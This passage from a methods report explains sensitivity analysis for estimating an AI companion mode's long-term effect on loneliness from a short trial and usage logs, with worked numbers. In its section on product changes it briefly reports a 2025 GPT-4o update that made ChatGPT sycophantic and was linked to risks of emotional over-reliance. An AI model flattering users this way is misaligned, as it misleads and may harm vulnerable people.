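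Biases can also cancel between groups of people. If lonely young people seek out the mode and lonely older people avoid it, both arms may look unbiased on average. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups*, therefore look for the largest bias in any subgroup. They measure bias as an error in the estimated effect, not as a value of Γ. In the Women's Health Initiative data, their subgroup test finds a bias of at least 0.25, while a test of the average finds only 0.11. A bias of 0.32 would be needed to explain away the apparent benefit for women under about 60 who had recently reached menopause, so they do not reject that finding. The test needs a flexible model of how bias varies between people. In simulations, a linear model made the test reject values larger than the true bias, so its result was no longer a valid lower limit.

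*The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem is general. For the effect at each combination of recorded traits, trial data can give a lower limit on the sensitivity parameter, but never a useful upper limit without further assumptions. The proof adds a very large bias that affects only people with one rare combination of traits. If the combination is rare enough, those people almost never appear in a sample, so no test can rule the bias out. The companion example avoids this problem only because it has no recorded traits and a yes-or-no outcome. If the hidden factor is S(1) or S(0), its strength is exactly 2, but some other hidden factor, such as bereavement, could still affect use more strongly.

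An upper limit is possible if we assume that the bias changes smoothly from one kind of person to the next, without spikes. Fawkes and colleagues develop a method based on this assumption. In a simulation that satisfied it, with 1,000 trial participants, their 95% intervals contained the true effect 78.5% of the time. Smoothness seems reasonable for age but is harder to defend for traits like a recent divorce, where a small recorded difference may separate people who choose very differently.

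Long-run effects pose a further difficulty because the trial measures confounding of S, while the analyst cares about confounding of Y. For example, planning to move to a new city does not make people lonelier at week 4, so the limits of 1.69 and 2 would be the same whether or not anyone had such plans.

### Why 2 does not refute a conclusion that breaks down at 1.77

The trial shows that Γ is at least 2, but this lower limit describes how users and non-users differ in S(d). The bounds around the long-term estimate of 0.12 include zero once Γ reaches 1.77, where Γ measures only the confounding that remains among people with the same S(d). The trial's limit therefore doesn't show that the case for long-term harm has failed, even though it is above 1.77.

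The remaining Γ is exactly 1 if latent unconfoundedness holds, however strongly S is confounded, and at least 2 if the movers exist. The trial's week-4 results are identical in both cases, so they cannot show whether the remaining Γ is above or below 1.77.

The breakdown value for the logs alone at month 12 is a closer comparison. It is 2 and covers all hidden confounding of Y. An analyst who believes that Y is at least as confounded as S would have to use a Γ of at least 2, so the bounds from the logs alone would include zero. With the limit of 1.69, the logs could still support a conclusion of harm, but only just.

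That belief needs a reason, because confounding can fade. If most users were bereaved people who recover within the year, the raw month-12 difference of 0.18 could be correct, with Γ = 1 for Y. The week-4 limits are still useful for questioning optimistic choices. Someone who reports month-12 bounds from the logs alone at Γ = 1.2 is assuming that confounding has shrunk considerably since week 4, and should explain why.

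### Benchmarking against recorded traits

When there is no trial, researchers often judge Γ by treating a trait they recorded as if it were unmeasured. Suppose the companion logs recorded who lives alone, and that among people with the same S(d), 30% of users and 20% of non-users do. Learning that someone lives alone would multiply their odds of using the mode by 1.5. An analyst might then argue that no hidden factor is likely to matter more than living alone, and that a conclusion that holds for Γ up to 1.77 is safe.

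The argument holds only if hidden factors resemble recorded ones. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) notes that a benchmark does not bound the actual confounder unless researchers assume that the confounder is, in effect, interchangeable with the recorded traits. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) adds that in the marginal sensitivity model, omitting the hidden factor must cause the same worst-case error for an individual as omitting the recorded one. This looks doubtful for the companion mode. Companies record what is easy to record, such as devices, payments and past usage, while people turn on a companion for reasons they may not have told anyone. Planning to move multiplies the odds by 5, and researchers could not have inferred that from anything about living alone.

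McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, point out that omitting one trait at a time is misleading if several are similar. If the logs contained both living alone and being unmarried, either could partly stand in for the other, so each would look unimportant when omitted alone. Omitting them together avoids this. McClean and colleagues build the comparison into the model by limiting unmeasured confounding to a multiple of measured confounding, so the confidence intervals also reflect uncertainty about how strong the measured confounding is. They acknowledge that a researcher could still choose weak traits as the benchmark and make a fragile result look robust.

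Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2025), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, ask what "as strong as the recorded traits" should mean in linear regression. They imagine a large set of traits, a random half of which are recorded. A sensible measure of the omitted traits' strength relative to the recorded ones should then be close to 1. They prove that the most widely used measure, proposed by the economist Emily Oster, can converge to any number if the recorded traits are related to the omitted ones. Twelve papers in the top five economics journals calculated this measure in 2024 and 2025. Other measures pass the test, but that doesn't mean the traits recorded in a real dataset are a random half of all the relevant traits.

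Benchmarking can mislead, as a Microsoft product release shows. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) studies a Windows feature that the company switched on for a random group of devices while other users could opt in. The data cover two weeks in December 2022, and 4.5% of devices in the opt-in sample had the feature. The best observational estimate was that the feature reduced its target outcome by 54%, compared with 43% in the experiment. The observational estimate still passed the usual benchmarking check easily, since a hidden confounder as strong as the strongest recorded one could not have brought it to zero.

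The check gave the right answer, since the feature did reduce the outcome, but it didn't test whether the estimate was the right size. Young and Dillon recommend also testing against values other than zero, such as the cost of the treatment. They also advise checking how well the recorded traits predict the outcome. In their data, those traits explained almost none of its variation, which makes them a weak benchmark because a hidden confounder could easily be stronger.

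### Negative controls

A negative control outcome is something the treatment could hardly affect. If it still differs between treated and untreated people after adjustment for recorded traits, the two groups must differ in some unrecorded way. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) gives the example of infection within ten days of vaccination, before the vaccine has had time to work. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) also describes negative control exposures, which are treatments known to have little effect on the outcome of interest.

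For the companion mode, the negative control could be whether a close relative dies during the first month. The mode doesn't cause such deaths, so a higher rate among users would mean that more of them were already facing a loss when they turned it on. Equal rates wouldn't rule out confounding, because shyness or plans to move could still bias the long-term comparison.

Converting the difference into a value of Γ for loneliness also requires assuming that hidden factors are related to the control in much the same way as to loneliness. Loneliness measured before the mode launched would probably satisfy this assumption better than deaths in the family. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) develops a benchmark of this kind, which assumes that confounding after treatment is no stronger than the confounding visible in earlier periods. This benchmark would miss the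 confounding from the movers if their plans had not yet affected how lonely they felt.

### Trials that reach month 12

Only a trial that lasts until month 12 can measure the confounding that the breakdown value of 1.77 refers to. Suppose the company ran one, the movers exist, and the true long-term effect is 0.02. The bounds around the estimate of 0.12 first include 0.02 when Γ is about 1.59, so the confounding that remains among people with the same S(d) would be at least that strong. Because the trial would also record week-4 and month-12 loneliness for the same people, the analyst could use each arm and each week-4 group separately, which would raise the lower limit to 2. This is above 1.77 even though the effect is positive, because the movers do not bias the estimate as much as a factor of that strength could.

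By then the company would no longer need Γ for this feature, because the trial would have measured the long-term effect directly. The value of Γ would be useful for the next feature, if people choose it for similar reasons. Some participants would leave before the year ended, so their outcomes would be observed only until they left. *Benchmarking Observational Studies with Experimental Data under Right-Censoring* (2024) extends comparisons between trials and observational data to such outcomes.

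The Windows data give reason for caution about applying such a figure to another outcome. Young and Dillon also examined a general measure of device performance, and for that outcome adjusting for recorded traits removed all the bias. Hidden confounding was a serious problem for only one of the two outcomes, even though the feature, the devices and the people who opted in were the same for both.

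## What changes when people use the system for months and can stop at any time?

By month 12, some of the people who turned the companion mode on will have stopped using it, so "the effect of the companion mode" could mean at least three things:

| Effect | One group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Brief use | Mode on for four weeks, then off | Mode never on |
| Sustained use | Mode on for all twelve months | Mode never on |
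| Offering access | Everyone can start and stop as they like | Nobody has the mode |

Brief and sustained use are identical until week 4, so the trial measures the early effect of both. If the researchers then remove the mode, a longer follow-up would measure the effect of brief use. If they leave it available, the follow-up would measure the effect of something close to an offer, preceded by four compulsory weeks. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that economists developed surrogate methods for treatments that end, such as job training. Those methods are biased when applied to a permanent product change, unless continued treatment after the trial has no further effect.

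In the logs, a user is anyone who turned the mode on, whatever they did afterwards, so the logs fit none of the three definitions exactly. The estimate of 0.12 under latent unconfoundedness therefore describes what would happen if everyone turned the mode on and then kept or dropped it as they liked. It also assumes that users in the logs kept the mode on until week 4, as the trial participants did. If many stopped using it in week 2, S(1) would mean different things in the logs and the trial.

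The effect of offering access is easier to bound. If the offer doesn't affect the half of the population who decline it, the effect is 0.5 × (0.36 − b), where b is the month-12 rate that users would have had without the mode. With no assumption about b, this lies between −0.32 and 0.18, half the width of the worst-case range for everyone using the mode. The effect is 0.07 under latent unconfoundedness and 0.04 under equi-confounding. A company deciding whether to ship the mode probably cares most about this effect, while someone deciding whether to keep using it cares about the effect of sustained use.

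### When harmed users quit

Sustained use is much harder to study, because how people feel affects whether they continue. Take 1,000 users, and suppose that the mode makes 140 of them lonely and helps nobody, which matches the effect of 0.14 among users under latent unconfoundedness. Many of the harmed users then quit but remain lonely:

| | Kept using | Stopped | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made lonely by the mode | 20 | 120 | 140 |
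| Lonely with or without it | 80 | 140 | 220 |
| Not lonely in either case | 500 | 140 | 640 |
| **Total** | **600** | **400** | **1,000** |
| **High loneliness at month 12** | **17%** | **65%** | **36%** |

At month 12, 17% of people still using the mode are lonely, compared with 18% of people who never used it. If an analyst counts people who stopped as non-users, the rate among non-users rises to 31%. The mode then appears to cut loneliness almost by half, although it caused all the harm in the table.

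An analyst could try to correct for this by using the week-4 scores, since lonely people quit more often:

| Users at week 4 | Kept using | Month-12 rate among them | Stopped | Month-12 rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely (400) | 120 | 0.33 | 280 | 0.71 |
| Not lonely (600) | 480 | 0.125 | 120 | 0.50 |

The standard correction, the g-formula, averages the rates among people who continued over everyone who started, which gives 0.40 × 0.33 + 0.60 × 0.125 = 0.21. Simply adding later loneliness scores to a regression would be worse, because earlier use partly determines those scores, and controlling for them would remove some of its effect.

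The corrected rate of 0.21 is still slightly below the 0.22 that users would have had without the mode. But in this example quitting neither helps nor hurts, so if all 1,000 had continued, the rate would have been 0.36. The g-formula fails because it requires sequential unconfounding, which means that among people with the same recorded history, the decision to continue must be unrelated to how they would fare if they continued. Here people quit because of harm that appeared after week 4, and the analyst has no record of that harm.

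### Allowing for hidden reasons to stop

The Γ model for one decision also applies to the decision to continue. At Γ = 2, people who were lonely at week 4 and stopped could have had a month-12 rate between 0.17 and 0.67 if they had continued. For people who were not lonely at week 4 and stopped, the range is 0.06 to 0.25. The rate for all users under sustained use then lies between 0.15 and 0.32. This range includes the 0.22 expected without the mode, so the analyst could no longer conclude that sustained use is harmless. The range widens to reach the true rate of 0.36 when Γ is about 2.9.

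*Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Tan, 2023) extends this to any number of decisions. Twelve monthly decisions give 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns of use, and analysts usually compare "always" with "never". At each decision, the analyst considers people who have used the mode so far and have the same recorded history. The analyst assumes that learning how lonely one of them would be at month 12 under continued use would change that person's odds of stopping by at most a factor of Γ. Γ can differ between decisions, and if it is 1 at every decision, sequential unconfounding holds.

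Tan derives sharp bounds for this model. The bounds reflect the constraint that the hidden differences at each decision must average out to the quit rates in the data, which rules out some extreme cases. They are the same whether Γ limits how much can be inferred about stopping from the final outcome alone or from the outcome and all the intermediate measurements together.

In a two-period numerical study, Tan fixes the estimate that assumes no hidden confounding at 60 and changes other features of the data. Halving the chance of treatment in each period raises the upper bound, because the outcome of interest is observed for fewer people. The bound also rises when outcomes are harder to predict, as it does with a single decision. Tan computes these bounds from simulated samples of 100 million and leaves methods for ordinary samples to later work.

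### How small allowances compound

Even a small Γ compounds over repeated decisions. If a hidden trait raises the odds of use by 10% at each decision (Γ = 1.1), the combined factor over a year is 1.1¹² = 3.1 for monthly decisions and 1.1⁵², or about 142, for weekly ones. To keep the combined factor below 2 over a year, an analyst would have to set Γ at about 1.06 a month or 1.013 a week. A value of Γ for repeated decisions therefore means little unless the report also gives the time between them.

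An invented example in Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, shows how much bias this can cause. Translated to the companion mode, half of all people are isolated, isolation alone determines who is lonely at month 12, and the mode has no effect. Everyone decides afresh in each period whether to use it, with roughly even chances, but isolated people's odds are 1.1 times those of other people. Among people who used the mode in every period, lonely people outnumber the rest by a factor of 1.1 to the power of half the number of decisions:

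| Decisions in the year | Lonely, among those who always used it | Lonely, among those who never did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (monthly) | 64% | 36% |
| 52 (weekly) | 92% | 8% |

More data would not reduce this bias. In practice there would also be too little data, since only about one person in 4,096 would use the mode in all twelve months, and almost nobody would use it in all 52 weeks. Namkoong and colleagues found estimation difficult beyond ten decisions even in their simulations.

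The figure of 142 is too pessimistic for people who use the mode continuously until they quit for good. In Tan's formula, one decision can raise the estimated rate by at most a factor of π + (1 − π)Γ, where π is the share of people who continue. If 90% of the remaining users continue each month and Γ is 1.1, this factor is 1.01, which compounds to 1.13 over twelve months. Splitting the same rate of quitting into weekly decisions also gives 1.13, because a trait that raises the odds of quitting by 10% every week raises total quitting by roughly 10%. Compounding is a much bigger problem when people repeatedly stop and restart, which seems likely for a companion.

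### Restrictions that keep the bounds usable

Namkoong and colleagues narrow the bounds by allowing hidden confounding at only one known decision. Their main example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor's first decision about antibiotics may reflect conditions that nobody recorded, but later treatment follows protocols based on recorded vital signs. In a simulation with a true Γ of 5, their method supports the conclusion that immediate antibiotics are better for values of Γ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which multiplies or divides each outcome's weight by Γ, supports it only up to 1.75. In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children with no hidden confounding, the corresponding limits are 2.78 and 1.32.

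Restricting confounding to a single decision could suit an AI tool at work if employees choose privately whether to enrol and the employer then renews licences according to recorded usage, but not an AI companion that people can drop any evening for their own reasons. Namkoong and colleagues suggest allowing two to five confounded decisions, but that makes the calculation much harder and would need a different method.

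Another approach restricts what the hidden factors can be. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, bound the long-run average outcome over an unlimited number of decisions. Their hidden factors may be fixed traits, or shocks that arise independently in each period, but past treatment must not influence them. They warn that without this condition an analyst may have to be "exponentially conservative". Shyness could satisfy the condition, but the condition excludes the mechanism that anyone worried about growing dependence most wants to study, such as the mode causing friendships to lapse and the loss of friends then leading people to use the mode more.

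Fixed traits alone are not enough either. Isolation is fixed in the example with 52 decisions, and the bias is still very large. Kallus and Zhou also require that the outcome depend only on recorded conditions and that the process have reached a steady state, which is unlikely for a new product within a year.

Analysts can also assume a limit on the share of people who are confounded, as they can for a single decision. *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models* (2022) includes a model of this kind, and its methods cover treatments that vary in amount, such as hours of use. *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) lets analysts tighten the limit for particular groups, for example where an unrecorded genetic risk is known not to matter at certain ages. Its framework covers treatments that change over time and effects that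 pass through intermediate outcomes, but it assumes no hidden confounding between those intermediate outcomes and the final one. An unrecorded, long-standing illness that causes both early and late loneliness would violate this assumption.

### Chaining short-term relations

Huang and colleagues avoid the problem of self-selected use by working only with a randomised trial. They use it to estimate how people's situations change over a short period with and without the treatment, then apply the same changes repeatedly until they reach the date of interest.

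Suppose the companion trial had also measured loneliness at the start, when 25% of each arm had high scores. Over the four weeks, the trial finds these rates:

| | High loneliness at week 4, if lonely at the start | If not lonely at the start |
|---|---|---|
| With the mode | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Without the mode | 0.55 | 0.15 |

These figures reproduce the trial's overall rates of 0.30 and 0.25. In the second four weeks, the rate with the mode is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.32, while the rate without it stays at 0.25. The difference grows from 0.05 to 0.07, then 0.078, and levels off at about 0.083 well before month 12. Under treatment invariance, the effect could not exceed 0.05, but here the mode makes more people lonely in every period. If people had the mode for only the first four weeks, the difference would shrink to 0.02 by week 8 and almost vanish by month 12.

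The chain needs surrogacy at every link, and its version of comparability requires the relation between consecutive periods to stay constant. Huang and colleagues mainly use a linear version, because with many intermediate outcomes, estimating a separate rate for every combination would take too much data. They also describe a weaker form of comparability that allows the relation to drift equally in both arms.

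### Evidence from WeChat

They test the method on two long experiments at the Chinese messaging platform WeChat. The outcome is the number of days a week on which people use its search function. One experiment covered 1.3 million users for seven weeks and added shortcuts to recently used apps. The other covered 3.6 million users for 20 weeks and displayed trending topics. Huang and colleagues use the first few weeks to predict the rest, and compare the result with constant extrapolation, which assumes that the average effect so far will persist:

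| Experiment | Weeks used | Bias, chained | Bias, constant | Squared error, chained | Squared error, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 2 | 0.087 | 0.479 | 0.327 | 0.342 |
| Shortcuts | 3 | 0.199 | 0.401 | 0.324 | 0.263 |
| Shortcuts | 4 | 0.165 | 0.393 | 0.314 | 0.243 |
| Topics | 8 | 0.098 | 0.274 | 0.233 | 0.106 |
| Topics | 9 | 0.048 | 0.272 | 0.136 | 0.103 |
| Topics | 10 | 0.158 | 0.258 | 0.201 | 0.096 |

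The chained method has less bias in every row. From two weeks of data on the shortcuts, it predicts an effect of 1.347 in week 7, when the actual effect was 1.278. Its estimates are also more scattered, because an error in one period carries into the next. Huang and colleagues report a 59.8% reduction in bias with no increase in mean squared error, which counts both bias and scatter. But the chained method's squared error is higher than that of constant extrapolation in five of the six rows. Constant extrapolation is simpler, and it might well come closer for a company that needs a single estimate from one experiment.

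The trending topics experiment is the more relevant test for slow effects. The feature's effect fluctuated for seven weeks with no obvious downward trend, then declined after week 8, and WeChat did not launch the feature. Huang and colleagues suspect a novelty effect, in which people respond strongly to something new and then lose interest. Their main estimates for this experiment use at least eight weeks of data, twice the length of the companion trial.

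In both experiments, the feature stayed on the screen whether or not anyone used it. The estimates therefore measure the effect of sustained access, including any loss of interest. This helps when people can quit, because an analyst can compare everyone who had access with everyone who did not. To do the same for the companion mode, a company would have to randomise access, let participants stop, and include their continued use among the intermediate outcomes. The existing trial provides no information about quitting because everyone complied.

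### Habituation and growing dependence

Huang and colleagues test what happens when surrogacy fails. They first remove some of the intermediate outcomes, which makes the estimates worse. They also add an artificial influence on the treated group that bypasses all the recorded outcomes, and find that the estimates remain stable while it is small. This second test is weaker than it looks because the artificial influence averages zero, so it adds noise to the outcome without changing the true average effect. If people let friendships lapse while their loneliness scores stay low, the average effect does change, and the chain's estimate would not reflect that change.

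To simulate a failure of comparability, they change the relation between the intermediate outcomes and the final outcome in a single period. The bias grows with the size of the change, and their tests detect the change. But the tests can only compare periods with data, so four weeks of data cannot reveal a change that begins in month 6.

Suppose the companion mode raises the chance of loneliness by 0.05 in each four-week period at first, as in the trial, but by 0.10 from month 6 because people come to depend on it. The true difference at month 12 would be about 0.17, twice the chained estimate of 0.083. If people instead get used to the mode and it stops affecting them after month 6, the true difference at month 12 would be close to zero. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, and also if the effect stayed at 0.05 throughout.

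A company could test whether the mode's effect changes over months of use by randomly giving some people access six months before others. If the effect over the four weeks after the second group starts differs between the two groups, the company should not chain four-week estimates from new participants to reach month 12. This comparison would take at least seven months, but it could detect growing dependence within a year.

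## What if trial participants, logged users or the product itself differ?

Every calculation that combines the companion trial with the logs applies the trial's week-4 rates, 0.30 with the mode and 0.25 without it, to the deployed population. This requires an assumption called external validity. Obradović states the assumption for early and late outcomes together, but proves that the bounds need only the early rates to carry over. Trial participants could have quite different prospects for month 12 without invalidating the bounds, because all the information about month 12 comes from the logs. Kawato's proxy design also requires the detailed interview and the loneliness score to be related in the same way in both populations.

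If the early rates don't carry over, the difference between the logs' 0.20 and the trial's 0.05 may not come from confounding at all. Suppose no hidden factor affects who turns the mode on. The deployed population's rates would then be 0.40 with the mode and 0.20 without it, the trial would have recruited people whom the mode affects less, and the raw month-12 difference of 0.18 would be correct. As Athey and colleagues point out, an analyst who takes this view has little reason to use the trial.

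### Who signs up

List (2026), in *Two Selection Problems, One Bias Term*, shows that non-random sign-up produces the same bias term as letting people choose their own treatment according to how much they gain from it. In the companion example, the mode raises week-4 loneliness by 0.10 among people who would choose it and by nothing among the rest. The trial's result therefore depends on how many of each kind volunteer:

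| Would-be users among participants | Rate with the mode | Rate without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 50%, as in the population | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Enthusiasts might be the first to volunteer for a companion trial, or they might stay away to avoid four weeks without the companion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had the second problem in a study that randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI (METR, 2026). More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks this biased its estimate of the speedup from AI downwards.

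The company could ask participants, before assigning them, whether they would turn the mode on, and then reweight the participants so that their answers match the population's even split. Reweighting corrects only for who takes part. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) separates differences between people from differences between settings, which can change the effect even when the people are identical. One difference in setting is that a researcher tells trial participants to keep the mode on for four weeks.

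### A check that can only refute

If external validity holds, the trial's rates must lie within the ranges that the logs alone allow at week 4, which are 0.20 to 0.70 with the mode and 0.10 to 0.60 without it. If the trial is sound and sampling error is negligible, a rate outside its range refutes external validity.

A rate inside the range proves little. Trial rates of 0.22 with the mode and 0.58 without it would pass, although they would mean that the mode cuts loneliness by more than half. The check is strictest for the option most people choose. If only 5% of people used the mode and the rates in each group stayed the same, the trial's rate without the mode would have to lie between 0.19 and 0.24, so the actual 0.25 would fail. The rate with the mode could be anything from 0.02 to 0.97.

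Analysts can repeat the check within each age group or country, which may expose a failure hidden in the average. They can also test external validity jointly with the assumption of no hidden confounding, as *Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies* (2023) does, but if the joint test fails, they can't tell from it which of the two is false.

### Letting the trial's rates be wrong

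Under latent unconfoundedness, the calculation for the companion mode simplifies to

long-term effect = 0.10 + 0.40 × (week-4 rate with the mode − week-4 rate without it)

If each trial rate may be off by 0.05 for the deployed population, the difference in brackets lies between −0.05 and 0.15 instead of being exactly 0.05. The estimate of 0.12 becomes a range of 0.08 to 0.16. Other assumptions rely more heavily on the trial:

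| Assumption | Trial rates exact | Each may be off by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.41 to 0.59 | −0.41 to 0.59 |
| Latent unconfoundedness | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Equi-confounding | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.13 |
| Treatment invariance | −0.006 to 0.032 | −0.03 to 0.10 |

Equi-confounding is the most fragile assumption because any error in the early effect carries over in full to the late effect. Under latent unconfoundedness, only 40% of the error carries over, so the range includes zero only once each rate may be off by 0.20.

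The analyst can relax external validity and latent unconfoundedness together. Let η be the possible error in each trial rate and δ the additive limit on hidden confounding. For η up to 0.10 and δ up to 0.20, the lower end is 0.12 − 0.8η − δ. Raising η from 0 to 0.05 lowers the breakdown value of δ from 0.12 to 0.08.

*Using a Two-Parameter Sensitivity Analysis Framework* (Yu, Karmakar and colleagues, 2024) also uses one parameter for each problem, though it combines two separate estimates of the same effect. It examines how not nursing affects the weight of mother monkeys. The trial had 18 monkeys aged six to eight, while the breeding colony included females aged three to 18. The parameter for external validity covers the animals outside the trial's age range.

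An AI trial that excludes minors has the same problem. If minors are a fifth of the deployed population and the trial's rates hold for adults, the week-4 rate for everyone lies between 0.24 and 0.44 with the mode and between 0.20 and 0.40 without it. The long-term estimate becomes 0.04 to 0.20, before the analyst uses any log data on minors. Alternatively, the analyst can restrict the logs to adults too and make a claim about adults only.

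### When participants ignore their assignment

In a real trial, some people assigned to the mode would leave it off, and some of the control group would open a rival companion app. The usual remedy is to estimate the effect of being assigned to the mode, regardless of what people then do. Obradović points out that this is impossible for the long-term outcome, because the trial never records Y and nobody in the logs received an assignment. The effect on people who comply can't be estimated for the same reason. Dropping everyone who didn't follow their assignment would leave two self-selected groups.

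The bounds can account for non-compliance if the analyst treats the missing week-4 outcomes as unknown. In the earlier case, 16% of the first arm left the mode off, so the rate with the mode lies between 0.26 and 0.42. Suppose that 20% of the control group used a rival app, 18% used no companion and were lonely, and 62% used no companion and were not lonely. The rate without a companion then lies between 0.18 and 0.38, and the estimate under latent unconfoundedness becomes 0.05 to 0.20. Obradović's optimisation can account for non-compliance in the same way under other assumptions about the links.

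The analyst can also redefine D = 0 as "without this mode, but free to use anything else". Controls who open a rival app then count as compliant. This definition suits a company deciding whether to ship the mode, but not a parent who wants to know how companions affect people. It also requires non-users in the logs to have had similar access to rivals. If rivals became popular between the year of the logs and the trial, "without the mode" means something different in each source.

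Researchers have to measure what people did. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a trial with 625 participants, a Chrome extension blocked AI assistants and recorded the date of each person's first violation. A browser extension does not record app use on a phone, so a trial of an AI companion would need records from phones as well.

### When month-12 outcomes are missing

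Suppose that 30% of users and 30% of non-users have no month-12 record, and that the rates of 0.36 and 0.18 come from the rest. If the missing outcomes could be anything, then

- the users' rate lies between 0.70 × 0.36 = 0.25 and 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55
- the non-users' rate lies between 0.70 × 0.18 = 0.13 and 0.13 + 0.30 = 0.43

The raw difference of 0.18 widens to a range of −0.17 to 0.43, even before accounting for confounding. With unrestricted confounding as well, the long-term effect could be from −0.59 to 0.71. If latent unconfoundedness holds and 30% of records are missing at each level of early loneliness, the range is −0.22 to 0.38. *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026) credits Horowitz and Manski with early work on such bounds for experiments with missing data.

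Many analysts compare only the people who have records, which assumes that people without records fared the same. Another common method carries each person's last score forward. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) uses this method and acknowledges that it assumes no effect on anyone who quit. Both assumptions look poor for a companion app that surveys people in the app. In the earlier example of selective quitting, 65% of users who stopped were lonely at month 12, compared with 17% of those who continued.

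We can get a range in between by limiting how much the missing people's rates of loneliness may differ from those of similar people with records. If the limit is x, the raw difference lies between 0.18 − 0.6x and 0.18 + 0.6x, as long as all rates stay between 0 and 1. The lower end reaches zero at x = 0.30, where 6% of the missing users and 48% of the missing non-users would be lonely. Differences that large are hard to believe if the company reaches people by email, but less so if it loses touch with everyone who deletes the app. Real losses can exceed 30%. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) had follow-up answers from 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users after about a year.

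### Lee bounds

If researchers randomised access and followed people to month 12, a method published by the economist David Lee in 2009 could narrow the range. It concerns only people who would answer the final survey with or without the treatment, the "always-responders". Its main assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the mode never makes anyone less likely to answer. Everyone who answers in the control group is then an always-responder. The group with the mode also contains people who answer only because they have it, and *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (2026) gives their share as

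(response rate with treatment − response rate without) / response rate with treatment

Suppose that 80% of people with the mode answer and 32% of those respondents are lonely, while 60% of controls answer and 20% of those respondents are lonely. The share to remove is (0.80 − 0.60)/0.80 = 0.25, so 25 of every 100 respondents with the mode are not always-responders, but nobody knows which 25. If all 25 are lonely, the rate among the remaining 75 is 7/75 = 0.09. If none are, it is 32/75 = 0.43. Subtracting the control rate of 0.20 puts the effect on always-responders between −0.11 and 0.23, compared with worst-case bounds of −0.26 to 0.34 for everyone.

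If both groups respond at the same rate, nothing needs trimming and the effect on always-responders is a single number. But equal rates can also occur when the mode makes some people leave and others stay, which violates monotonicity. The method also requires random assignment, so it can't be applied directly to the companion logs, even with 30% missing in both groups.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, shows that trimming can leave the sign of an effect uncertain. On one task, the researchers trimmed 23.7% of the control group and got bounds of −7.01 to −3.34 around an estimate of −4.96, so the effect stayed negative. On another, they trimmed 29.3% and got bounds of −1.58 to 1.90 around an estimate of 0.77, so the effect could be positive or negative. They warn that monotonicity is less clear-cut for the second task. Later extensions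 of Lee's method let the direction of monotonicity depend on recorded traits, which would help if the mode made young people easier to survey but older people harder to survey.

### When the product changes

A year of logs may cover several products with the same name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI connected this behaviour with risks involving mental health and emotional over-reliance, the same outcomes a companion study would measure. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had already had five major updates since its launch.

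Even a dated model version may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same test eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June on a GPT-4o endpoint with an August 2024 date in its name. The effect was strong in May but zero in every June run. The paper infers that the model changed without notice, though this is only one case.

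Replacing the model is a larger change. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported in November 2026 that users complained the new GPT-6.2 was worse. Differences between models can also affect safety. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT generations and found that GPT-4o scored highest on the safety of its advice in every phase of the conversations.

Some companions disappear altogether. At least two Chinese platforms removed user-made companions on 15 July 2026, the day new rules took effect, according to 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a report on people who lost an AI partner. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October and might close if it found no buyer, according to 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026). Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes research in which some users grieved after only a personality update. If a company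 withdrew its companion in month 10, loneliness measured at month 12 would partly reflect that loss.

Updates can also cause a gap between the trial and the logs. If the logs come from last year's version and the trial tested this year's, the week-4 effects could differ because the company improved the mode. An analyst who attributes the whole gap to confounding would then correct for confounding that isn't there. Comparing the trial with logged users who started using the mode in the same weeks avoids this.

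To make a claim about a new version, the company can run another four-week trial and reuse the old links from week 4 to month 12. If the new version had a week-4 rate of 0.34, the estimate under latent unconfoundedness would rise from 0.12 to about 0.14. The links may also have changed. If each link with the mode moved by up to 0.03 either way, the estimate would range from 0.11 to 0.17.

Boyarsky and colleagues' method can help when a company has tested several versions. They use it to predict the effect of microcredit in Bosnia from experiments in six other countries. Six countries give only five independent comparisons, but the model has nine terms for local conditions, so larger samples in each country would not be enough to determine the effect in Bosnia. The analyst has to limit how much each condition can matter.

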